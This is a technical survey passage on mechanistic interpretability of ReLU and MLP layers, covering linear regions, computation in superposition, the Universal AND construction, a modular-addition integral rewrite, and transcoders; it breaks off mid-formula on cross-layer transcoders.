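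Black and colleagues give each region a spline code, a list of ones and zeros recording which gates are on across a chosen run of layers. Neighbouring regions differ in one gate. Within a single layer, switching one gate adds or removes one neuron's contribution to W₂GW₁, so neighbouring regions usually transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring regions instead of a direction, and they tested three predictions of this idea.

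They expected small parts of the activation space to have a single meaning. To check, they ran a clustering algorithm on activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. Most clusters had one recognisable subject, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Clustering the spline codes also gave coherent groups, such as "http" with "https", even though the codes leave out the activations' exact values. This is only weak evidence that regions are the right unit, since similar inputs should have similar activations anyway. Directions also did well in the same experiments. Most of the 64 directions they extracted from one layer of GPT-2 small, using a standard factorisation method, seemed to have a single meaning.

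They next predicted that training would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To test this, they counted the gates that differed between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activation vectors. In a trained image classifier, this density was slightly higher for images of different classes, and the difference grew in layers closer to the output. The effect is small, but it is the paper's best evidence that boundaries are related to meaning, because an untrained network did not have the same pattern.

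The results only partly supported the last prediction, that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the predicted class where the vector crossed many boundaries. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero. As the vector was scaled up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed in many places.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that transformers rescale each vector before passing it to a layer. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it into a different polytope, so the reader argued that training should favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable but replied that a network can have both kinds of structure. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, rescaling never moves a vector out of its polytope.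 Sharkey added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearities.

The commenter was not persuaded, because every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. That fact alone can't show that polytopes help anyone understand what a network has learned. In the commenter's view, nonlinearities turn meaningful directions in one layer into new meaningful directions in the next, and the task is to explain how. The point about random networks is correct, so the case for polytopes has to rest on measurements like the boundary densities.

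Another reader asked how polytopes would help separate "sunny day" from "duck" in a photograph of a duck on a sunny day. Sharkey called this one of the major open research questions. Black and colleagues also acknowledged in the paper that they had no way to break a region's meaning into features that could be understood independently. Rewriting a network in terms of features requires such a breakdown.

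### Exact accounts of one input at a time

Explaining one prediction requires only one region. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this fact in a method called ReLU Region Reasoning, or Re3, which records which neurons are on for an input and calculates how much each feature contributes to the output within that region. Re3 reproduced individual predictions without error on several benchmark datasets of tables and images. The algebra guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. Barua and colleagues also found that activations were sparse and that some neurons dominated, which could help someone simplify or debug a network, but Re3 does not shorten the list of regions.

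Current language models have no exact linear regions, because their activation functions are smooth and because attention and normalisation are nonlinear too. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless wrote a model's output for one input sequence as a sum of matrices applied to the input tokens' vectors, with one matrix per token. This requires freezing three things at the values they take on that sequence:

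- the size by which normalisation divides each vector;
- the nonlinear part of each activation function, such as one of the two factors in SwiGLU;
- the attention patterns.

The remaining computation is linear. Golden applied the method to six families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The matrices reproduced the output vectors with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard 32-bit precision. The ordinary matrix of derivatives, computed without freezing, did not.

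For example, the function z·sigmoid(z) equals 1.76 at z = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.88. Freezing the sigmoid gives the rule 0.88z, which is exact at that point. But at z = 1 the rule gives 0.88 instead of 0.73, and at z = −2 it gives −1.76 instead of −0.24. A ReLU's rule stays exact until a gate switches, while this one becomes inexact as soon as z moves away from 2. Golden notes that the matrices differ for every sequence and fail even for slightly different inputs. We therefore can't use them to predict how replacing a word would change the output, because the replacement would also change the frozen values.

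Golden did find structure in the matrices. In Llama 3.2 3B, each is 3,072 by 3,072, with about 9.4 million entries, but a few directions account for most of its effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "one". In a pilot test, Golden took an intermediate matrix calculated for "The Golden Gate" and blended its effect into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that a matrix can carry some information from one prompt to another, but Golden gives only three examples, and they don't show that the matrix describes how the model handles the new prompt.

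### Averaging over inputs without listing regions

Predicting a network's average output may not require listing its regions. Suppose a pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its gate is on half the time, and the average output of the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. We can use this to find the average of |x₁ − x₂| when both inputs are independent and have this distribution. The pre-activation of each of the two neurons has standard deviation √2, so the network's average output is 2 × 0.40 × √2, or about 1.13. This calculation accounts for every combination of gates without going through them one by one.

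Deeper layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell-shaped distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks statistics of the distribution from layer to layer. These are the neurons' averages, their covariances and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure departures from the bell shape. Simple formulas give the new statistics after each matrix multiplication, and a series of polynomials approximates them after each activation function.

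In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, the method estimated the average output more accurately than running random inputs through the network. This held for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, the method needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy.

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explain in a companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that their method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the method would need a way to identify them. It also gives an average rather than features, so it would not meet our standard for a rewriting even if it worked on trained networks. But it shows that one can learn something that holds across all of a network's regions without listing them.

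### How linear trained MLP layers are

The number of regions a layer could have is a poor guide to how much its behaviour varies between them. If the matrices W₂GW₁ are nearly the same for all inputs that occur in practice, a single matrix will describe the layer well. Several experiments have measured how close trained layers come to this.

An informal 2023 experiment studied Pythia-70M, a small language model, using sparse autoencoders trained on the activations before and after its MLP layers. The experimenters predicted the features after a layer from the features before it, once with a linear map and once with a small MLP. They counted a feature as linear if the linear map's error exceeded the MLP's by less than 0.001, after adjusting for the size of each layer's activations. By this standard, 78% of features were linear in layer 1, and between 96% and 99.1% in layers 2 to 5.

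Some of the resulting rules are easy to read. When the experimenters added a penalty for using many connections, one feature became

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each word stands for a feature that is active on it. Another was 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for such words soon after a quotation. It was therefore active mainly on "said" without a preceding quotation.

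The percentages probably overstate how linear the layers are. The experimenters acknowledged that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Because the error is averaged over all tokens, a rarely active feature can pass even if the linear map predicts it badly when it is active. A few features failed by a wide margin. In layer 5, the largest gap between the two errors was 1.56, while the next largest was 0.012. The worst cases were often unusual features with very high activations, some of them active on the first few tokens of a text. The rules also describe correlations, and the experimenters had not tested whether changing an earlier feature changes the later one as predicted.

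Farnik, Lawson and colleagues did test such changes in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained a pair of sparse autoencoders around an MLP layer, with 32 features active on each side. The training also penalised the Jacobian, a table of how much each output feature responds to a small change in each input feature. For a ReLU layer, these slopes come from the matrix W₂GW₁ of the current region. The Pythia models they studied use GELU, so the slopes vary gradually. The penalty left far fewer large slopes, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations only slightly less well. The slopes were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights.

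A slope describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature over its normal range while holding the others fixed, and recorded the effect on one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 such pairs, 88% of the relationships were linear. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line. The remaining 2% were neither. In a larger test on Pythia-410M, they subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation, which had a median of 2.5, and the slope correctly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

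This is better evidence than the 2023 fit, because the researchers changed the features directly. But varying one feature at a time can't rule out interactions. For example, the product x₁x₂ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, even though the two variables interact. So we can't conclude from the 88% that the features' separate effects can be added up. The sample also included only features that were already active, leaving out those that a change might switch on. Some of the linearity came from the training method, since ordinary sparse autoencoders gave a noticeably lower share of linear relationships.

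In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured how replacing an MLP layer with a linear map changes the whole model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Balogh fitted each layer's map to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the increase in perplexity from replacing one layer at a time.

| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
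|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out its first layer, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. In Pythia-2.8B too, replacing the first layer did by far the most damage, while replacing a middle layer worsened performance by less than 4%. All six models use GELU or similar functions, so these results may not apply exactly to ReLU networks.

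A layer can be far from linear even if replacing it with a linear map barely raises perplexity. Balogh points out that an MLP layer that adds little to the residual stream leaves the stream almost linear, even if the layer itself is very nonlinear. Small errors also accumulate, and replacing twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%. By briefly retraining the other layers after each replacement, Balogh replaced five of the model's 24 layers without raising perplexity, but retraining changes the network we set out to explain.

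Balogh then trained a simple classifier to decide, for each token, whether to use the linear map or the original layer. In GPT-2, it could send between 25% and 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. This range partly reflects how Balogh trained the classifier, normally by labelling the half of the tokens that the replacement harmed least as suitable for the linear map, so it doesn't directly measure how many computations are linear. The classifier was only slightly better than chance at picking out individual tokens, but it worked because the nonlinearity made little difference for most of them. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map increased a token's prediction loss by a median of 0.003, but by at least 0.45 for one token in twenty.

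A fixed list of tokens that need the nonlinearity would be useful, but Balogh did not find one. The results did not support Balogh's first idea, that these tokens might be function words such as "the" and "of". Balogh then listed 221 tokens for which the linear map in layer 12 did badly on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of these, 149 appeared often enough to check in other Wikipedia articles. The linear map still did badly on only 31.5% of the 149, and it did better than the original layer on 26.8%. The correlation between the tokens' results in the two sets was 0.04, and with a set of fiction it was −0.06.

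The surrounding text was slightly more informative than the token itself. Balogh also sorted the activations entering three of the layers into 20 clusters per layer, and none was consistently linear or consistently nonlinear. A researcher therefore can't set aside a fixed list of words, or one of these clusters, for separate study and use a linear description for the rest of a layer's inputs.

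## How a ReLU layer computes new features across many neurons

The car neuron ReLU(window + wheel − 1) uses a whole neuron to compute one new feature. A layer made only of such neurons could compute at most one new feature per neuron. But a layer can compute many more if it spreads each new feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several new features. Researchers call this computation in superposition. It goes beyond storing features in superposition, because the layer has to produce features that earlier layers had not computed.

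### Twenty-eight ANDs from fourteen neurons

Take eight features, A to H, each either absent (0) or present (1). They form 28 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair with one neuron each would take 28 neurons. The layer below, made up for this example, does it with 14. The name of each neuron lists the four features it reads, all with weight 1:

ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG,
BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

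Each neuron subtracts 1 from its input and applies ReLU, so its output is positive only when at least two of its four features are present. Any two features share exactly three neurons, and any three share exactly one. The next layer finds the AND of two features by averaging the three neurons they share.

If only A and B are present, the neurons ABCD, ABEF and ABGH output 1, and the other eleven output 0.

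| Pair | Neurons the pair shares | Their outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | ABCD, ABEF, ABGH | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| AC | ABCD, ACEG, ACFH | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| CD | ABCD, CDEF, CDGH | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| CE | ACEG, BCEH, CDEF | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The average should be 1 for AB and 0 for the other 27 pairs. It is 1 for AB, but it is 1/3 for 15 of the other pairs, because one of the three neurons for each of those pairs also reads both A and B. A second ReLU removes this error, since 2·ReLU(average − 1/2) is 1 for AB and 0 for every other pair. The same formula works whichever two features are present.

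ReLU creates the conjunctions in the 14 neurons, and in the next layer it removes the noise that features cause by sharing neurons. It can remove this noise only when few features are present. For example, if C is present as well as A and B, then AB reads 4/3, but AD reads 2/3 when it should read 0, and passes the threshold.

An exact neuron-by-neuron description of this layer can fail to show what the layer computes, even though each neuron is easy to understand by itself. Written as interaction terms, neuron ABCD has six pairs, four triples and one set of four. The whole layer has 154 such terms, and listing them doesn't show that the layer computes 28 separate ANDs. Averaging across neurons makes each AND visible. For example, ABCD, ABEF and ABGH share only one term, the AND of A and B, so averaging them keeps that term at full strength and cuts all the others to a third.

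### Universal AND with random connections

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call the task of computing the AND of every pair among m features Universal AND. They prove that one ReLU layer can do it with far fewer neurons than pairs when m is large. Their construction works like the one above, except that each neuron reads a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability p. The neuron gives every feature it reads a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −1. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both features.

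Suppose there are 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, and the layer has 10,000 neurons, each of which reads any given feature with probability p = 0.1. About 100 neurons then read both features in a given pair. If one member of the pair is present along with one unrelated feature, about 10 of those 100 neurons also read the unrelated feature and output 1, so the computed value of the pair's AND is about 0.1 instead of 0. If neither member is present but two unrelated features are, only about one of the 100 neurons reads both of them, and the error is about 0.01.

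These errors grow with the number of features present. When six are present, the readout is about 0.5 for a pair with one member present and about 1.4 for a pair with both. The construction therefore needs a limit on how many features are present at once.

A smaller p would reduce the overlaps, but each pair would share fewer neurons, so its average would depend more on chance. Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons, which gives each pair about (log m)⁴ shared neurons. For a fixed limit on the number of features present, they prove that a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough to keep every readout within ε of the right answer. The number of pairs grows as m², much faster than this width, so the number of ANDs per neuron increases without limit as m grows.

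This result describes how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, but it gives little information about networks of practical size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with logarithms to base 2, the factor (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to about 2.5 trillion, which is more than the 500 billion neurons needed to give every pair of features its own neuron.

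If the features entering the layer are themselves in superposition, the layer can estimate each one by projecting its input onto that feature's direction, then use the estimates in the same construction. Both steps are linear, so they combine into one weight matrix. Errors in the estimates raise the required width to about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with ReLU layers that only reduce noise. They sketch a proof that such a network can emulate deep circuits of logic gates, provided that few gates are on at once.

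A wide enough layer with random weights also provably supports Universal AND. The readout for the AND of two features adds the activations of neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those where the signs differ. Being able to read an AND from a layer's activations is therefore not evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it. To find out what a layer contributes to the network's computation, we have to look at what later layers read from it.

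Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be far from real networks. It covers only features that are present or absent, and they consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

### How short the description can be

If few features are present at a time, the number of dimensions a vector needs to store m′ features grows only as log m′. Computing new features takes many more dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* by counting the possible tasks. For example, a layer might compute 1,000 ANDs, each of a pair chosen from 1,000 features. There are about 2 to the power of 18,900 different ordered lists of 1,000 pairs, so weights that can specify any one of them must contain about 18,900 bits. If the weights are 8-bit numbers in a single square matrix, the layer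 needs at least 49 neurons.

In general, computing m′ output features requires at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each parameter has a constant number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. If it also consists of a constant number of square matrices, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to this limit, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons when at most two input features are present.

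The bounds assume that a single architecture must be able to compute any list of ANDs, in any order, when only its weights change. They hold for almost all lists in a large family, but not for every list. The construction of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons without contradicting the bounds because it computes universal AND, which is one particular list with all the pairs in a fixed order. The bounds still apply when the network is wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a specified set of test inputs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, Adler and Shavit can prove only a weaker bound.

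The counting argument doesn't depend on how a network works, so the minimum length it gives also applies to descriptions written in terms of features. Naming one of 1,000 features takes about 10 bits, so a plain list of 1,000 pairs takes about 20,000 bits, close to the minimum of 18,900. A readable list of formulas can therefore be nearly as short as any description of such a layer, but if the ANDs follow no pattern, no rewriting can be much shorter.

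### Reading codes from the signs of weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) extracts such lists from the weights of small trained networks by looking for "feature channel codes". A code is the set of neurons on which a layer computes one new feature. For example, a layer can compute the AND of x₃ and x₆ on neurons 4 and 10 by giving both inputs a weight of 1 into those two neurons and 0 into all others. With a constant of −1, each of the two neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The columns for x₃ and x₆ in the weight matrix are then identical, which shows that the layer combines these inputs, and the positive entries show on which neurons.

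One experiment used a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, trained on a formula of eight ANDs joined by OR, with each input in exactly one AND. The raw weight matrix showed no obvious pattern. But when the columns of paired inputs were placed side by side, and only the neurons with a positive weight to the output were kept, the two inputs in each pair had almost the same weight in every remaining row. The code for x₃ and x₁₁ consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, where both inputs had positive weights. These neurons had negative constants, as computing an AND requires. Neuron 4 belonged to the codes of four pairs, so its value alone could not show which pair was present.

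Among the neurons with a negative weight to the output, paired inputs tended to have weights of opposite sign, which cancelled when both inputs were present. This helped suppress false positives. For example, when x₃ was present with x₄, which is from a different pair, neurons 0 and 4 wrongly raised the output, but neuron 3 lowered it.

Placing paired columns side by side requires knowing the formula in advance, but a simple automatic method can also find the pairs. It takes the absolute values of the weights and matches each column with the one it correlates with most strongly. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the method almost always recovered every pair.

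Adler and colleagues found similar codes in networks trained on formulas with negated inputs and on a one-dimensional version of a vision task. Nearly all the networks had one hidden layer and inputs of 0 or 1. They also tested how many ANDs a network could compute, using 32 inputs, ANDs of four inputs each, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, so, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, these networks did not really compute in superposition. Codes also shared neurons in the 16-neuron network, which had enough neurons for each of its eight ANDs to have its own, so sharing does not show that a network has run out of neurons.

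### Whether training produces computation in superposition

In an early example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each absolute value takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs separately. When inputs were rarely nonzero, the networks handled more than 20 by sharing neurons among inputs.

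In a smaller network, two neurons worked together. One behaved roughly like h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), with a weight of 1/2 to the first output and 2 to the second. When x₂ = −1, it correctly adds 1 to the second output but wrongly adds 1/4 to the first. When x₁ = 1, it correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. The other neuron pushes the second output below zero whenever x₁ is positive, and a ReLU on the output turns this negative value into 0.

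In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have a clearer case. Their network had 50 neurons and appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with lower error than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from a linear part of the task, not from computing extra nonlinear functions. A connection around the ReLU layer mixed the inputs slightly, so training in effect required the layer to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small numbers. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero, and also when they continued training an existing network without M.

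Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training measured errors. With the usual squared errors, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. With fourth powers, it computed all 100 about equally well. One error of 1 adds as much to the total as four errors of 1/2 when errors are squared, but four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. Fourth powers therefore penalize ignoring a function completely more than making smaller errors on several. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave the same kind of solution.

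In the resulting network, each input has a code of five to seven neurons, with weights of about 0.34 into those neurons and about −0.02 into the others. The output weights approximately invert the input weights. To test the codes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the values that one input produced onto another input's neurons. Every time, the strongest output became the one for the other input. A description made up of only the codes and three numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, while computing half the functions perfectly gave a loss 28 times as high. Sharing neurons reduces accuracy, and Shi and colleagues note that the outputs were on average only about 81% of their correct size.

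Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal AND itself, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs present at a time. They learned a different solution from the small random subsets in the proof. Every neuron read every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, this divides the neurons into four groups. If each neuron has a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs are present, the outputs are:

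| v₁ | v₂ | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for v₁, −0.25 for v₂ | −0.25 for v₁, 0.1 for v₂ | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two groups whose weights are equal, subtracting the two groups whose weights are unequal, and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Without the ReLU, the same combination would be zero in every row because the linear contributions cancel. Other inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it.

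Every neuron contributes to every AND in this solution, so a researcher who kept only the largest weights would not find it. Newgas's networks used it even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron. The solution stopped working when about ten or more inputs were present at once.

Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but the result depends on the task and on how error is measured. These small networks do not show how common this is in language models, which train on a different loss. Computation in superposition would require language models to remove noise, and there is some indirect evidence that they do. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely altered its output, but they call this weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim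 that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models.

### A trained layer rewritten as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, rewrote one trained ReLU layer almost completely. Their network adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means it outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. It represents a as a point on a circle, (cos ka, sin ka), for each of a few values of k, and represents b the same way. Its attention is fixed and averages the points for a and b. The average lies along the line at angle k(a + b)/2, so the ReLU layer has to double this angle to give k(a + b). Earlier researchers had worked out these input and output features, but had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every possible input.

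Most of the layer's 512 neurons work mainly with a single value of k. Let s stand for k(a + b)/2. Leaving out a scaling factor that is the same for all neurons with that k, each neuron computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where φ is an angle specific to the neuron. Its weight to the score for a possible answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The angle in the output weight is almost exactly twice the one in the input, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. The exact area, for φ from −π to π, is

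∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

Even five neurons give a good approximation. With s = 0, kc = 0 and angles of 0, ±72 and ±144 degrees, the five ReLU outputs are 1, 0.309, 0.309, 0 and 0. The weights of the three active neurons are 1, −0.809 and −0.809, so the weighted sum of the outputs is 0.5. Multiplying this by the spacing between the angles, 2π/5, gives 0.63, compared with an exact area of 0.67.

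The angle doubling comes from the absolute value in ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear part, z/2, adds up to zero over the circle. The absolute value is the same for a cosine and its negative, so it repeats twice in each full turn. No single neuron doubles an angle, so examining the neurons one at a time would not reveal the operation.

Yip and colleagues used the integral to calculate limits on the layer's error from its weights, without running every input. The limits were tight enough to be informative, and the pattern also held in 150 other trained transformers. The analysis also explained why the network uses additional frequencies twice as large as the main ones. The scores contain the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, and the additional frequencies compensate for this.

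This rewriting was possible because researchers already knew the features on both sides of the layer, and because the fixed attention left the ReLU as the only important nonlinearity. Most importantly, the neurons formed a regular family in which only the angle φ varied, so one formula could describe hundreds of them. The neurons in a layer that computes 1,000 unrelated ANDs don't form such a family, and by Adler and Shavit's counting argument, no comparably short formula can describe that layer.

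## Replacing ReLU layers with sparse features, and tracing one prompt at a time

Yip and colleagues could write their layer as an integral partly because they already knew its input and output features. Nobody has a complete list of features for a language model, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can suggest one. Farnik and colleagues trained one SAE on the vectors entering an MLP layer and another on the vectors leaving it, to work out how the incoming features produce the outgoing ones.

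This plan doesn't explain the layer itself, because the original neurons still do all the computation between the two SAEs. As in the account of linear regions, the rate at which a window feature changes a car feature is a sum over the neurons that are on. SAE directions usually involve many neurons, so this rate can change whenever any of them turns on or off.

A rate measured on one sentence is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on other sentences. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the layer. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

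### Linearising the layer around each input

A short project in early 2024 used these rates anyway. The researchers took an SAE feature computed after an MLP layer, ran the model on one piece of text, and calculated how the feature responded to small changes in the residual stream before the layer. These slopes form a direction in the residual stream. Comparing that direction with the vector for each word in the vocabulary suggests which words would activate the feature.

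This worked well enough to reveal unexpected behavior in models with one or two layers. One feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, but the slopes suggested that it would also respond to a Hindi character, and it did. For a feature active on the ending of words like "don't", the slopes misleadingly suggested that attention played no part. An experiment that replaced the attention layer's output suggested that it did.

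In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approximation to whole models. They estimated the effect of changing a feature by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of the model's output. The estimate is inaccurate when the change is large enough to switch gates. In the earliest layers, where the estimates were too low, the researchers improved them by averaging the slope over ten points between the feature's old and new values.

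Their test case was the choice between verb forms such as "has" and "have". About 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance when the researchers fixed everything else at its average value, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each error term is a whole vector containing whatever an SAE failed to reconstruct, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also left out the first third of each circuit. The circuits show which features matter for a task, but their connections are still slopes measured on particular sentences.

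### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP layer instead of approximating it around each input. A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to imitate the original one while keeping most of its hidden units at zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, and each entry of z is the strength of one feature. A row of W_enc, called the feature's encoder, is the direction along which the feature reads the residual stream. The matching column of W_dec, its decoder, is the vector that the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

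‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises differences from the original layer's output. The other term adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. An SAE has almost the same formula, but its target is its own input, so it learns to describe a vector rather than a step of computation, as a transcoder does.

Now take feature i in one layer's transcoder and feature j in a later layer's. Through the residual stream, i contributes

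zᵢ × (decᵢ · encⱼ)

to the pre-activation of j. The strength zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is a virtual weight, so it is the same for every input. No gate appears in it, because the connection runs from the output of one ReLU to the input of the next. If the contribution travels through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's fixed matrix and the share of attention it gives to the earlier token.

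Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, replacing one MLP layer with its transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than using an SAE did, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. They also examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

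The researchers also tried the harder task of working out what a feature detects without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they traced the strongest contributions back to earlier features and identified those from their weights. One earlier feature had its largest weights from word fragments such as "kowski" and "chenko", and others appeared to detect English surnames, years, semicolons and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature detected semicolons in academic citations. They then read the text that activated it most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

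### One ReLU per feature

Transcoders move the nonlinearity from the neurons to the features. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, but a ReLU then acts on that sum, so everything said above about interactions inside a ReLU neuron also applies to a transcoder feature. A transcoder feature is still simpler to describe, because it depends on a list of weights, a constant and one gate, whereas an SAE feature depends on thousands of gates at once.

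A single gate also limits what a feature can compute. Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, illustrate this with a feature meant to be active whenever two digits add up to 5. If its pre-activation is a sum of one contribution from each digit and a constant, then

pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = pre(1, 3) + pre(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. To be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the feature needs both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The computation needs an intermediate step. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that act like entries in a table, each covering a particular combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Later features combine these entries into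 sums.

A transcoder can also match a layer's output while computing it differently. For example, the 14 neurons described earlier together compute the AND of every pair among eight features. A transcoder for them could have 28 features, one for each pair. The feature for A and B would be ReLU(A + B − 1), and its decoder would add 1 to each of the three neurons that take both A and B as inputs. If at most two of the eight features are present, this reproduces all 14 neurons exactly and is much easier to read. But if A, B and C are all present, the transcoder features for AB, AC and BC each add 1 to neuron ABCD, making 3, while the real neuron outputs 2. Training on sparse data would do little to correct this error, because it appears only on denser inputs.

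### Features that write to many layers

Per-layer transcoders often need a separate feature for the same concept in each of several layers. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. Each layer's transcoder then needs its own copy of the feature, and a diagram of the computation contains many chains of near-duplicates.

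To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)
ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

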